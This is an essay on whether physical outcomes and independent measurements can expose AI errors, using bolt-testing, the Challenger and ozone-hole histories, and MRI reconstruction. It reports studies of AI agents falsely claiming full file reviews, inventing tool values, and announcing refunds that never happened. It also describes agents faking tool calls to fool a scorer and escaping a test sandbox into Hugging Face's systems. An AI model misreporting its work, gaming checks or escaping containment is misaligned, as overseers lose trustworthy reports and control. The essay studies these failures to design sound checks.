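# Physical outcomes and experiments as a check on AI errors

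## The claim that physical outcomes expose AI errors

Checking an AI system against physical outcomes means comparing what the system produced with what then happened in the world, such as a laboratory result, the behaviour of a machine in service, or a reading from an instrument that the system had no part in. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether a steel bolt for a footbridge will hold 250 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 25 tonnes, and the system predicts that it will. A technician pulls the bolt in a testing machine, and it breaks at 190 kilonewtons. An AI system then summarises the machine's log for the engineer and reports that the test went well. The broken bolt is physical evidence that both the prediction and the summary were wrong.

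An engineer who reads only the summary will order the bolts, but wouldn't after checking in the laboratory. This section examines the claim that such a check is generally available, so that physical outcomes will sooner or later expose whatever an AI system gets wrong, however badly it garbles the paperwork.

### How an error can spoil the evidence against it

Wrong summaries are common in current systems. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve language models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded every tool call to determine which files the model had seen any part of. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw no line of at least one assigned file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did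 not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that part of the work was unfinished. The jobs were demanding by design, and simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these figures do not estimate rates for agent work in general.

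Agents also misreport their own actions outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user-reported cases of this, 10.3% of its collection. In one case, an agent left one of fifteen files unchanged but reported otherwise. It had defined the necessary function but never called it, and the user learned only later that the file was unchanged.

Errors in labels are harder to notice. Social scientists now use language models to sort large numbers of texts into categories, then run statistics on the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers 13 million such labels and 2,361 hypothesis tests, and puts the risk of a wrong conclusion at about one in three even for the best models it tested. The more common mistake was to miss a real effect, which gives readers no reason for suspicion. A dashboard can also be wrong when the instrument behind it fails. In *Fabrication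 After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed either reported a value that the tool never returned or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut these dishonest answers by an order of magnitude.

An AI system that reviews another's record can miss its errors. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that told customers a refund or booking had gone through when the database showed that it had not. These false reports accounted for 45–48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks. Checking the database could settle whether a refund existed, but five language models that judged the transcripts never scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they treated confident closing language as a sign that the job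 was done. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could verify the result independently, false reports made up only 3% of failures. Advani cautions that more settings of this kind need to be studied to establish the cause.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explains the principle with a lift. The outer door must open only when the lift is actually there. If it opened because the lift had been ordered to that floor, a delay could let a passenger step into an empty shaft. Wiener uses "feedback" to mean control based on actual rather than expected performance. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Richard Sutton and David Silver want feedback of this kind to play a much larger part in AI training. They propose agents that learn from signals such as resting heart rate, CO₂ levels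 and test results, and not only from human ratings.

### Outcomes, ground truth and the measurement chain

An *outcome* is what actually happens in the world after someone uses an AI output, regardless of what anyone reports about it. In the example, the outcome is that the bolt breaks. *Ground truth* is the best available measurement of an outcome, which people use as the standard for judging AI output. Here it is the testing machine's reading of 190 kilonewtons. If the machine's force sensor reads 5% too high, the ground truth is wrong by 5%, but the outcome is unchanged.

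The phrase "ground truth" makes this easy to forget. Woodhouse (2021) traced its origin in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*. The earliest use in the Oxford English Dictionary is in a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense seems to come from American military reconnaissance, though Woodhouse found no conclusive first use. Documents from early 1964 in the CIA's archive use the term for the actual conditions at a place that an aircraft's sensors had surveyed. In one of them, those conditions included hourly weather reports from the 24 hours before the flight. The term had reached civilian remote sensing by 1965 and later spread to computer science. Woodhouse would like to retire it because, in measurement theory, it can only be an "accepted reference value", obtained by a method that people believe is less uncertain than the one they are checking.

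Reference data in satellite mapping are rarely perfect, though analysts typically assume they are. Foody's *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* uses simulations to show that errors in these data can make a classifier's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy. The term "ground truth" is too well established in AI to avoid, but it is safest to read it as "accepted reference value".

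A *measurement chain* connects the broken bolt to the engineer's decision. It consists of the steps from an event to a decision: choosing what to measure, sampling, instrument, interpretation and report. Somebody chose to pull the bolt steadily instead of loading and unloading it a million times, and somebody took this bolt from a crate of two thousand. The machine registered the force, and then an AI system interpreted the log and wrote the report. Metrologists use a similar term, *measuring chain*, more narrowly. In the JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology, it covers only the path of a signal from a sensor to an output element, for instance from a microphone through an amplifier to a voltmeter. In the bolt example, everything in that narrower chain worked perfectly, and the problem arose after it.

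### Undirected error and adaptive corruption

It also matters whether anything has shaped a mistake to escape detection. An *undirected error* is a mistake that nothing has shaped in this way. Suppose the AI system looked up the strength of the wrong grade of steel. Its prediction is too high, and stays too high by the same amount while the engineer pulls one bolt after another. *Adaptive corruption* is distortion of a check by a system that aims to defeat the check and adjusts to it. A bolt supplier who learns that the laboratory always samples from the top of the crate can put the good bolts there. If the laboratory starts sampling from the bottom, it may catch him once, but then he will rearrange the crate.

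In one example from 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, running in a test that was meant to be isolated, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that some agents tried out ways of tampering with the record of their actions because they expected the scorer to inspect it. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

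Wiener drew the same distinction with two devils. The Augustinian devil is nature's disorder, which may take all our resources to uncover but does not then change its policy to confuse us again. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who bluffs, keeps his policy secret and changes it when he suspects that we have found it out. Wiener thought the difference affected how people work. A physicist can live by his best moments, since a good experiment stays good and nature will not exploit the bad ones, whereas a chess player can lose the game through one careless move. Computer security is like chess in this respect. Anderson and Needham observe in *Programming Satan’s Computer* that people routinely find bugs in well-known security protocols years after publication, although such a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. These protocols are hard to get right because a hostile opponent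 can alter the messages at will.

Scientists trust experiments because they have long used them to study nature, which can be hard to understand but doesn't try to deceive them. Whether that trust carries over to AI depends partly on whether the AI's errors are unintentional or meant to deceive.

### The six premises

"The world will show the error" sounds like one assertion. It is really a conjunction, and it helps to have the parts written down:

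1. The world fixes the outcome, and the AI's account of it does not.
2. The outcome reaches people by a path that the AI does not shape.
3. People measure enough outcomes for the error to show.
4. Using the AI does not alter the outcomes so as to hide the error.
5. People learn the outcome while correction is still possible.
6. The error is undirected, and nobody trained, chose or rewarded the system for good measurements.

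In the bolt example, each of the later premises can fail even if the first is true. Premise 2 fails if the engineer sees only the AI-written summary. Premise 3 can fail if one bolt in fifty is weak and the laboratory pulls five, because all five will hold about nine times in ten. Premise 4 fails if the AI system wrongly condemns a sound batch and the engineer scraps it, because no bolt from that batch will ever carry a load and the mistake will go undetected. Premise 5 fails if a bolt passes every test but gives way from fatigue after twelve years, with people on the bridge.

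Premise 6 has two parts because things other than hostility can also hide errors. If a company tries a thousand AI designers and keeps the one whose bolts do best in the testing machine, it may get bolts that are better suited to passing the test than to holding a bridge together, though no one intended this.

### Premise 1 and the Challenger accident

The best-known defence of premise 1 comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, ends with his statement that a successful technology must put reality before public relations, since "nature cannot be fooled". NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, or one expected loss in 300 years of daily flights. Working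 engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Neither estimate affected how the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, behaved. Likewise, the steel and the load determine whether a bolt breaks, and an AI system's summary written afterwards has no effect on the outcome.

Premise 1 seems right, but it covers only the physical event, such as whether a part cracks. People still decide whether a crack counts as a failure. Feynman describes how the rules for the turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines loosened over time. The Federal Aviation Administration treated a cracked blade as a failure, but the Shuttle programme came to count only a blade that had fractured completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed, even though blades had cracked. The premise applies clearly to bolts and blades, but much less clearly to something like customer satisfaction, where what people report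 is a large part of the outcome.

Premise 1 also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from a physical outcome. NASA knew that the O-rings had eroded on earlier flights. On one flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way into a ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was supposed to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-ring design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a fitted curve, and the data scattered by a factor of two above and below it.

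These people had physical evidence from several flights before the launch, and no AI system had interpreted it for them. They took the survival of earlier flights as proof of safety, and so they misread a warning as a reassurance at the interpretation step of the measurement chain. The same organisation did much better with the Shuttle's flight software, which Feynman praised. A separate group tested the software adversarially and treated any error it found as very serious. The boosters and the computers were subject to the same laws of physics, but the people responsible for them differed in whether they would let a bad result count against them. That willingness is an unstated assumption of the six premises.

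### Why the claim matters to the dispute over AI risk

Some of the gravest worries about AI concern systems with goals that persist from one task to the next, which might give a system reason to conceal its failures. A system without such goals will still make mistakes, perhaps harmful ones. But it has no lasting goal that the mistakes serve and no reason to defend them, so they should be undirected. If the other premises also hold, the world keeps producing evidence against each mistake until someone notices and corrects it, so the same damage does not continue indefinitely. Much optimism about AI rests on reasoning of this kind. Even John Wentworth, who is far from an optimist, grants in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that "we probably survive" if people can see the problems and iterate on them.

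The argument is serious, but the absence of lasting goals supports only part of it. That absence bears on premise 6, where it addresses deliberate concealment but not behaviour that training or selection may have favoured. It does not keep an AI system out of the measurement chain, increase the number of bolts that somebody pulls, or make a slow failure arrive sooner. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, nobody had instructed the agents to conceal anything, and the criterion for a false report did not depend on intent. Four out of five incomplete reviews still reached the user without a warning that files were missing.

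## When a measurement is independent of the AI it checks

The broken bolt was good evidence because the AI system had no part in breaking it, and the summary was bad evidence because the AI system wrote it. Premise 2 of the claim is that outcomes reach people by a path the AI does not shape. Most real measurements fall between these two cases because an AI system shapes some of the steps but not others. To judge how much such a measurement is worth, we need a definition of independence that allows for degrees.

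### Independence as a probability

An *independent check* is a check whose errors do not become more likely when the AI it checks is wrong. In symbols:

P(check wrong | AI wrong) ≤ P(check wrong | AI right)

Suppose a worn testing machine shows the wrong result, pass or fail, for one bolt in ten. It is an independent check on the AI's predictions if it shows the wrong result for no more than one in ten of the bolts that the AI got wrong. Independence is different from accuracy. A coin toss is independent of every AI system but will miss half of their errors. Even a very accurate machine is not independent if its few errors tend to fall on the same bolts as the AI's.

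Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and an independent check misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of cases pass with an error. But suppose that in 30% of cases the check relies on the AI's own output and so misses any error in it, perhaps because the technician compares the reading with a table of expected strengths that the AI filled in. The check then misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the AI's errors, and 3.7% of cases pass with an error.

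Adding a second check that relies on the same table in the same cases lowers the figure only to about 3.1%, even when the two checks' other mistakes are unrelated.

| Number of checks | Errors passing if the checks are independent | Errors passing if all the checks copy the AI in the same 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 3.07% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.007% |

Adding more checks of this kind can never bring the share of outputs that are wrong and pass every check below 3%, which is the AI's error rate multiplied by the shared fraction. In general, if the AI errs at rate *e*, the checks share its output in a fraction *s* of cases, and each of *n* checks otherwise misses errors at rate *m*, this share is *e*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*mⁿ*), which falls towards *es* as *n* grows. The remaining errors are *shared-cause errors*, mistakes that enter both the AI output and the check from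 one source, so that the two agree and are both wrong. Adding a single independent check to the contaminated one would instead cut the share from 3.7% to 0.37%.

Shared input would also lead a company to overestimate the AI system it bought, because the contaminated check would find errors in only 6.3% of cases, while the independent check would find them in 9%. The 30% figure may also be too low, since people probably rely on an AI system most in hard cases, where it is most often wrong. If the shared table covers 60% of the AI's errors, the floor is 6%, even if the table covers only 30% of cases.

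### How AI enters the measurement chain

An AI system can supply a shared input at any step of the measurement chain, beginning with the choice of what to measure. If the AI system that designed the footbridge also writes the test plan, and its model of the bridge leaves out vibration, the plan will probably leave out repeated loading. The bolts then pass every test in the plan. Physicists have nearly made this kind of mistake themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes a search for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles, in which the original apparatus would have recorded an event only if it contained a high-energy muon. Neutral currents do not produce one, so the apparatus would have found no neutral currents whether or not they existed. The experimenters changed the design only after hearing how much the search mattered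 to theory.

An AI system might choose which bolts to sample and send the laboratory only those whose strength it is least sure of. This saves money, but the laboratory never tests the bolts about which the system is confidently wrong. Doctors have long had a similar problem, called partial verification, when they give the definitive test only to some patients, often those who tested positive on a cheaper one. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that this practice distorts the apparent accuracy of the cheaper test.

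Software in the instrument may clean, sharpen or complete a signal before anyone sees it. An AI system may then interpret the reading, and chemists' dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, is partly about this step. The last step is reporting, where agents have claimed to have read files they never opened.

An *AI-mediated measurement* is one in which an AI system performs or shapes any of these steps. It can still be an independent check. For example, an AI system that reads the serial numbers stamped on bolts will sometimes confuse a 3 with an 8, but there is no reason to expect this more often on the bolts whose strength another system overestimated. The measurement may not be independent if the same cause produces errors in both systems.

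### Precedents in medicine and metrology

Medical researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with a *reference standard*, the best available way of telling who has the disease. *Incorporation bias* occurs when the reference standard includes the test being studied. First10EM's *Incorporation bias*, a page for emergency doctors, gives the example of troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases into the blood. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from troponin, so a study that compares a troponin test with the final diagnosis is partly comparing troponin with itself. The test then seems to detect more of the sick and clear more of the healthy than it really does. Using a different brand of troponin test for the diagnosis reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Troponin is only one input to the diagnosis, much as a forecasting model's output is only one input to the weather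 "reanalysis" that developers often use to score AI forecasts.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate. The Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in medical research, notes that incorporation can push the estimates down as well as up. It cites a finding that odds ratios, which measure how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones, were 60% higher on average in studies with two or more reference standards than in studies with one. But that finding concerns the use of several standards, which is a related but separate fault.

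A test can also bias its reference through the person who reads it. The Catalog of Bias' *Review biases* describes what happens when someone interprets one test while knowing the result of the other. Radiographers appear to read X-rays better if they have seen the reference report first. In a review of tests for endometriosis, the Catalog of Bias reports, the people running the new test knew the reference results in 42 of 54 studies. With AI, the bias can run in either direction. The system's data may already have included the answer it "predicts", or a technician who has read "250 kilonewtons" on the screen may round a flickering gauge upwards. The technician can avoid the second problem by writing down the reading before looking at the prediction. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (2022) recommends a tool that requires reviewers to assess the test and its reference standard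 separately, so that they don't overlook a poor standard because the test is good.

The JCGM defines *metrological traceability* as the property of a measurement result that can be related to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. The laboratory might compare its testing machine with a force sensor that a national institute has calibrated against known weights. If the machine reads 190 kilonewtons, the laboratory can then trace that number back to the institute's weights without relying on anything the AI produced.

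However, traceability does not cover every step between the bolt and the engineer. *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) sets out the American national measurement institute's position that using an instrument it has calibrated does not by itself make a result traceable. Whoever provides the result must document the measurement process and the chain of calibrations, and whoever uses it must judge the claim of traceability. The JCGM adds that a traceable result may still contain mistakes. The calibrations also end at the machine's display, so they do not cover the AI's summary. A similar record for the whole measurement chain, noting each step at which an AI system chose, filtered or interpreted something, would not remove the shared inputs, but it would show the engineer where to look for them.

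### A second AI as the check

Asking another language model whether the first one is right costs much less than taking a measurement. This would work well if models from different companies made unrelated mistakes. If fifteen models were each right only 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested such a vote among fifteen models. The vote was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was sometimes outvoted because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

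The same pattern appears outside Colombian law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a separate set with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

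Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong exam answers are more tempting than others, so people answering independently would also agree more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. Neither explanation applies as easily to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

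A user needs to know how often the second model repeats the first one's error, which none of these figures measures exactly. That rate depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first is, and on how often the two then give the same wrong answer. If the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it will repeat 30% of the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues observed the effect of shared errors when they used models to judge other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an incorrect answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked some of their right answers wrong.

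A second model is still better than nothing, and it can be much better if it has access to something the first one lacked, such as the customer database in Advani's study of false refunds. In that case, most of the independence comes from the database. If both models read the same garbled log, they have little basis for correcting each other.

### What happened to the ozone readings

The best-known story of software hiding a physical outcome is older than these systems, and the head of NASA's ozone processing team, Richard McPeters, called it a myth. In the usual version, a NASA satellite had been recording the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica for years, but the computers threw the low readings away as impossible, and NASA looked again only after British scientists found the hole from the ground. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*,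 writes that he kept hearing this version from fellow statisticians, none of whom could supply any facts, and that he eventually obtained an account from McPeters.

The satellite, Nimbus-7, went up in October 1978 with an instrument that measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Calculating the amount of ozone from that light required an assumption about how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software chose among 21 standard profiles that scientists had built from earlier observations. These covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged values below 180 as suspect but did not delete them.

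The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from its station at Halley Bay with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures the sun's ultraviolet light from the ground. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist at the Survey, wrote to NASA to report values of around 200 units and ask whether satellite data could confirm them. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there passed it on to the team in Maryland that managed them. The Maryland team could not have answered anyway, because it was about nine months behind and had not yet processed the October data.

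The data reached the team in the middle of 1984, and the number of flags jumped. Bhartia and McPeters date this to June, while Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, says processing began in August. The team suspected a fault in the satellite and looked for a ground measurement to check it against. The only one they had was from the South Pole station, which wrongly reported a normal 300 units because its operators had taken readings at the wrong wavelengths. That mistake was first reported in print in 1986. In October 1984 the station sent new readings, which agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a conference abstract on the low values. Joe Farman, Shanklin and their colleague Brian Gardiner published the Halley Bay results in May 1985, before the conference. In August NASA's scientists showed the first map of the hole, which was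 the size of a continent.

The popular version is wrong about the deletion and about when NASA noticed, but it is right that software set the low readings aside and that the first published report of the loss used data from a ground instrument. Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, though the abstract Schmidt posted gives their account some support. Farman, however, says in an interview quoted by a reader below Schmidt's article that the software was flagging about seventy per cent of the October data and "no-one was looking at it".

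The satellite's profiles came from earlier observations and included no total below 200 units. The models of the time predicted that industrial chemicals would reduce ozone worldwide by only about 1% per decade. Another scientist who relied on the same observations and models would probably have shared the team's suspicion of the satellite. The Halley Bay instrument measured the same ozone from the ground, by a different method, and other people maintained it. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* adds that Farman had new instruments by 1984, which gave the same low readings.

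The South Pole station was also independent of the satellite, yet it misled everyone. An independent check can still be wrong, but its mistakes are unlikely to track the error it is meant to expose. The operators' mistake in 1983 had nothing to do with the satellite's profiles, and correct readings the following October resolved the confusion. If the station had calculated its ozone values from the same profiles, the problem would have returned every spring.

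### Medical images with missing or invented parts

The software that turns a medical scan into a picture also has to make up for missing data. An MRI scanner samples the image's spatial frequencies, roughly the coarse and fine patterns that make it up, and the software reconstructs the image from those samples. Recording a complete set could take hours, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), but patients spend only minutes in the machine, so the scanner records only a fraction of the samples.

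Let *x* be the true image, *F* the operation that the scanner performs, and *y* = *Fx* the recorded data. If *Fd* = 0 for some detail *d*, then *F*(*x* + *d*) = *Fx*, and a patient with the detail produces the same data as a patient without it. The software therefore has to choose between the two images using a *prior*, an assumption about what images usually look like. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes that hand-written priors may cause visible losses, such as excessive smoothing. Neural networks learn their priors from earlier scans, and their mistakes can look like real anatomy.

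In 2020 Vegard Antun and colleagues drew wide attention to the danger by showing that imperceptible changes to a scan could make several neural networks produce severe artefacts, and that a network could fail to show a small structural change such as a tumour. The same year, some entries in the fastMRI challenge, a public competition to reconstruct images from incomplete scans, contained brain structures that did not exist, according to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026). *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* includes a knee image from which the reconstruction has removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. Astronomers have the same problem. In *CHEM* (2025), Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues show sharpened telescope images with plausible features that are absent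 from the sky.

An engineer might try to catch such errors by calculating what data the finished image would have produced and comparing them with the data the scanner recorded. This exposes invented structures that would have left a trace in the data. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) tested details that leave almost no trace (*Fd* close to zero). When these were added to brain scans, the network returned practically the same image as before, without the details. The comparison cannot reveal such a loss, because the image and the data agree. Scores for the whole image may not reveal it either, since a missing tear affects only a small part of the image.

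Suppose a diagnostic AI finds no tear in the reconstructed image of the knee, and an experienced radiologist looks at the same image and agrees. Her training differs from the AI's, but she can't see the tear either, because the image doesn't show it. For this error, she is no more independent than the technician with the AI's table. A slower, complete scan would be an independent check, and so would a surgeon's look inside the joint.

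We can't tell from the published examples how often this happens in hospitals. Researchers designed many of them to provoke failures, and a reconstruction that shortens a scan may do more good than harm. But NASA's software attached a flag to data that its profiles did not fit, while a network of this kind normally delivers a finished image without one. Some newer work tries to add such flags. The method of Li and colleagues, for example, marks the regions of an image where invented detail is likely. The MRI tutorial suggests reconstructing several types of scan of the same patient together, which makes a false structure less likely to appear in any one of them, provided that features do not leak from one type of scan into another.

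### The objection that all observation depends on theory

The ozone profiles and the image priors both raise the philosophical objection that every measurement rests on assumptions, so perhaps no information reaches us from the world without them. *Theory and Observation in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised January 2026) illustrates this with a thermometer. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature relies on claims about how thermometers behave, whether or not she has thought about them, and if those claims are false, her reading is worthless. In this sense all observation is "theory laden". If that ruled out independence, premise 2 would fail even for the bolt.

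A measurement that depends on theory can still be independent of the AI in the probabilistic sense. A thermometer can rely on any amount of physics, as long as that physics doesn't go wrong in the same cases as the AI. An AI system that misdiagnoses an infection has no effect on how mercury expands. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers no longer treat theory as a contaminant, because a number in a notebook means nothing without some theory of what produced it. *Terminal obsession* argues that investigators can trace and remove the influence of any particular theoretical assumption, even if they can't remove all of them at once. Brewer and Lambert conclude from psychological evidence that theory strongly affects what people see only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or calls for a difficult judgement. Theory is therefore more likely to affect how someone reads a faint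 shadow on a scan than whether they see that a bolt has broken in two.

The sociologist Harry Collins raises a harder version of the objection, the *experimenters' regress*. People trust a result because a good instrument produced it, but they judge the instrument by whether its results are correct, so the reasoning is circular when nobody yet knows the correct result. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, recounts an example from the 1660s. Christiaan Huygens found that a column of water purged of air stayed up in his vacuum pump when it was expected to fall. He took this as a sign that his pump was good, while Robert Boyle took it as a sign that the pump leaked. Collins holds that scientists escape the circle through negotiation, which is influenced by careers and reputations. People can reason in the same circle about an AI system if they discard the measurements it rates as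 implausible and then cite the remaining ones as proof that the system works.

Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves when six other experiments found none. The historian of physics Allan Franklin replied that scientists can escape the circle by calibrating the instrument on something other than the effect in dispute. For example, a new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen before anyone trusts it with an unknown substance. In the gravitational-wave case, the experimenters fed pulses of acoustic energy into their detectors. The six critics' detectors registered the pulses with high efficiency, but Weber's did not. Weber had used a different method of analysis and feared that switching to another would make him miss real waves. The critics therefore ran his method on their own data and still found no waves.

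Calibration leaves a gap, because an acoustic pulse is not a gravitational wave. Collins had pointed this out, and in a 2016 publication with Franklin he accepted that such tests are necessary but denied that they are sufficient in deep disputes. The gap may well be wider for a learned system than for a metal bar. A network that perfectly reconstructs images of a thousand healthy knees has passed a kind of calibration, but that is little evidence that it will correctly reconstruct a tear unlike any in its training data.

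When calibration can't settle whether an observation is real, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggests checking it with a different kind of instrument. Biologists see the same pattern of dots, known as dense bodies, in a cell through a light microscope, a fluorescence microscope and an electron microscope. These instruments rely on different physics and have different faults, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence", as *Experiment in Physics* puts it, if they all produced the same false dots. The argument depends on the instruments failing in different ways, much more than on how many there are or who made them. Two ozone instruments, one pointed down from orbit and the other pointed up from the ice, meet that condition better than fifteen language models that choose the same wrong answer about Colombian law.

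## Laboratory experiments and AI that interprets their results

An observation refutes a claim only if the claim ruled it out, even when several different microscopes confirm the observation. Experimenters have developed several habits that help ensure a claim rules out some possible observations. These habits apply both to AI systems' predictions and to people's claims about what AI systems can do.

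### What lets an experiment refute a claim

The broken bolt refuted the AI's prediction partly because the prediction was a definite number, given before the test. If the system had only called the bolt "strong", the engineer could have decided afterwards that 190 kilonewtons was strong enough. Researchers are tempted to reinterpret their own predictions in the same way, so many now *pre-register* their studies. Before the data arrive, they file a dated record of which result they will count and how they will analyse it. Organisers of blind prediction contests similarly require AI systems to make their predictions without seeing the results.

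A *control* shows what would have happened without the thing under test. The technician could pull a second bolt whose strength she already knows. If that one also breaks early, the machine's grips are probably at fault, and the AI may have been right. In a test of whether an AI system helps people do something, the control is a group of similar people who work without it. If people are assigned to the groups at random, then apart from the AI, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

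The experimenter also has to test rival explanations. A result changes the odds between a claim and a rival according to how strongly each predicted it:

odds after = odds before × P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)

Suppose the AI classifies a bolt as a particular high-grade steel, and the bolt holds 250 kilonewtons in a test. A slightly thicker bolt of ordinary steel would hold as much. The ratio between the probability of this result if the AI is right and its probability if the AI is wrong is therefore about 1, and the test gives almost no evidence about which steel it is, however accurately the machine measures force. A chemical analysis would give stronger evidence.

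The person or program that interprets a result should not have access to the prediction. Software can break this rule as easily as a technician reading a flickering gauge, for example by starting from the predicted answer and adjusting it until it fits the data.

### A trial of AI help for novices

By mid-2025, leading language models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory biology, including tests of planning experiments and troubleshooting failed ones. These scores raised the fear that a novice with a chatbot could learn to make a dangerous virus. But few studies had put people in a real laboratory, and those that had were either brief or limited to ten participants or fewer.

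Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance, four hours a day, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers.

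The team pre-registered completion of the three core tasks as its main outcome. Two coordinators who had no part in judging the results collected the samples and mixed those of the two groups together, so the staff who tested them could not tell which participants had used AI. This blinding also guarded against bias when, after the eight weeks, the team lowered the pass mark for one task because the original did not suit the materials it had supplied. The team did not yet know who was in which group, so it could not have known which group the change would favour.

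Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

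After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

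In a companion study to the trial, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 and 9 people, but the actual numbers were 4 and 5. The forecast for the AI group was far too high. However, the forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 27/12, or 2.25, and the trial can't exclude this, because its interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that novices with these models mostly fail, but much weaker evidence about how much the models help.

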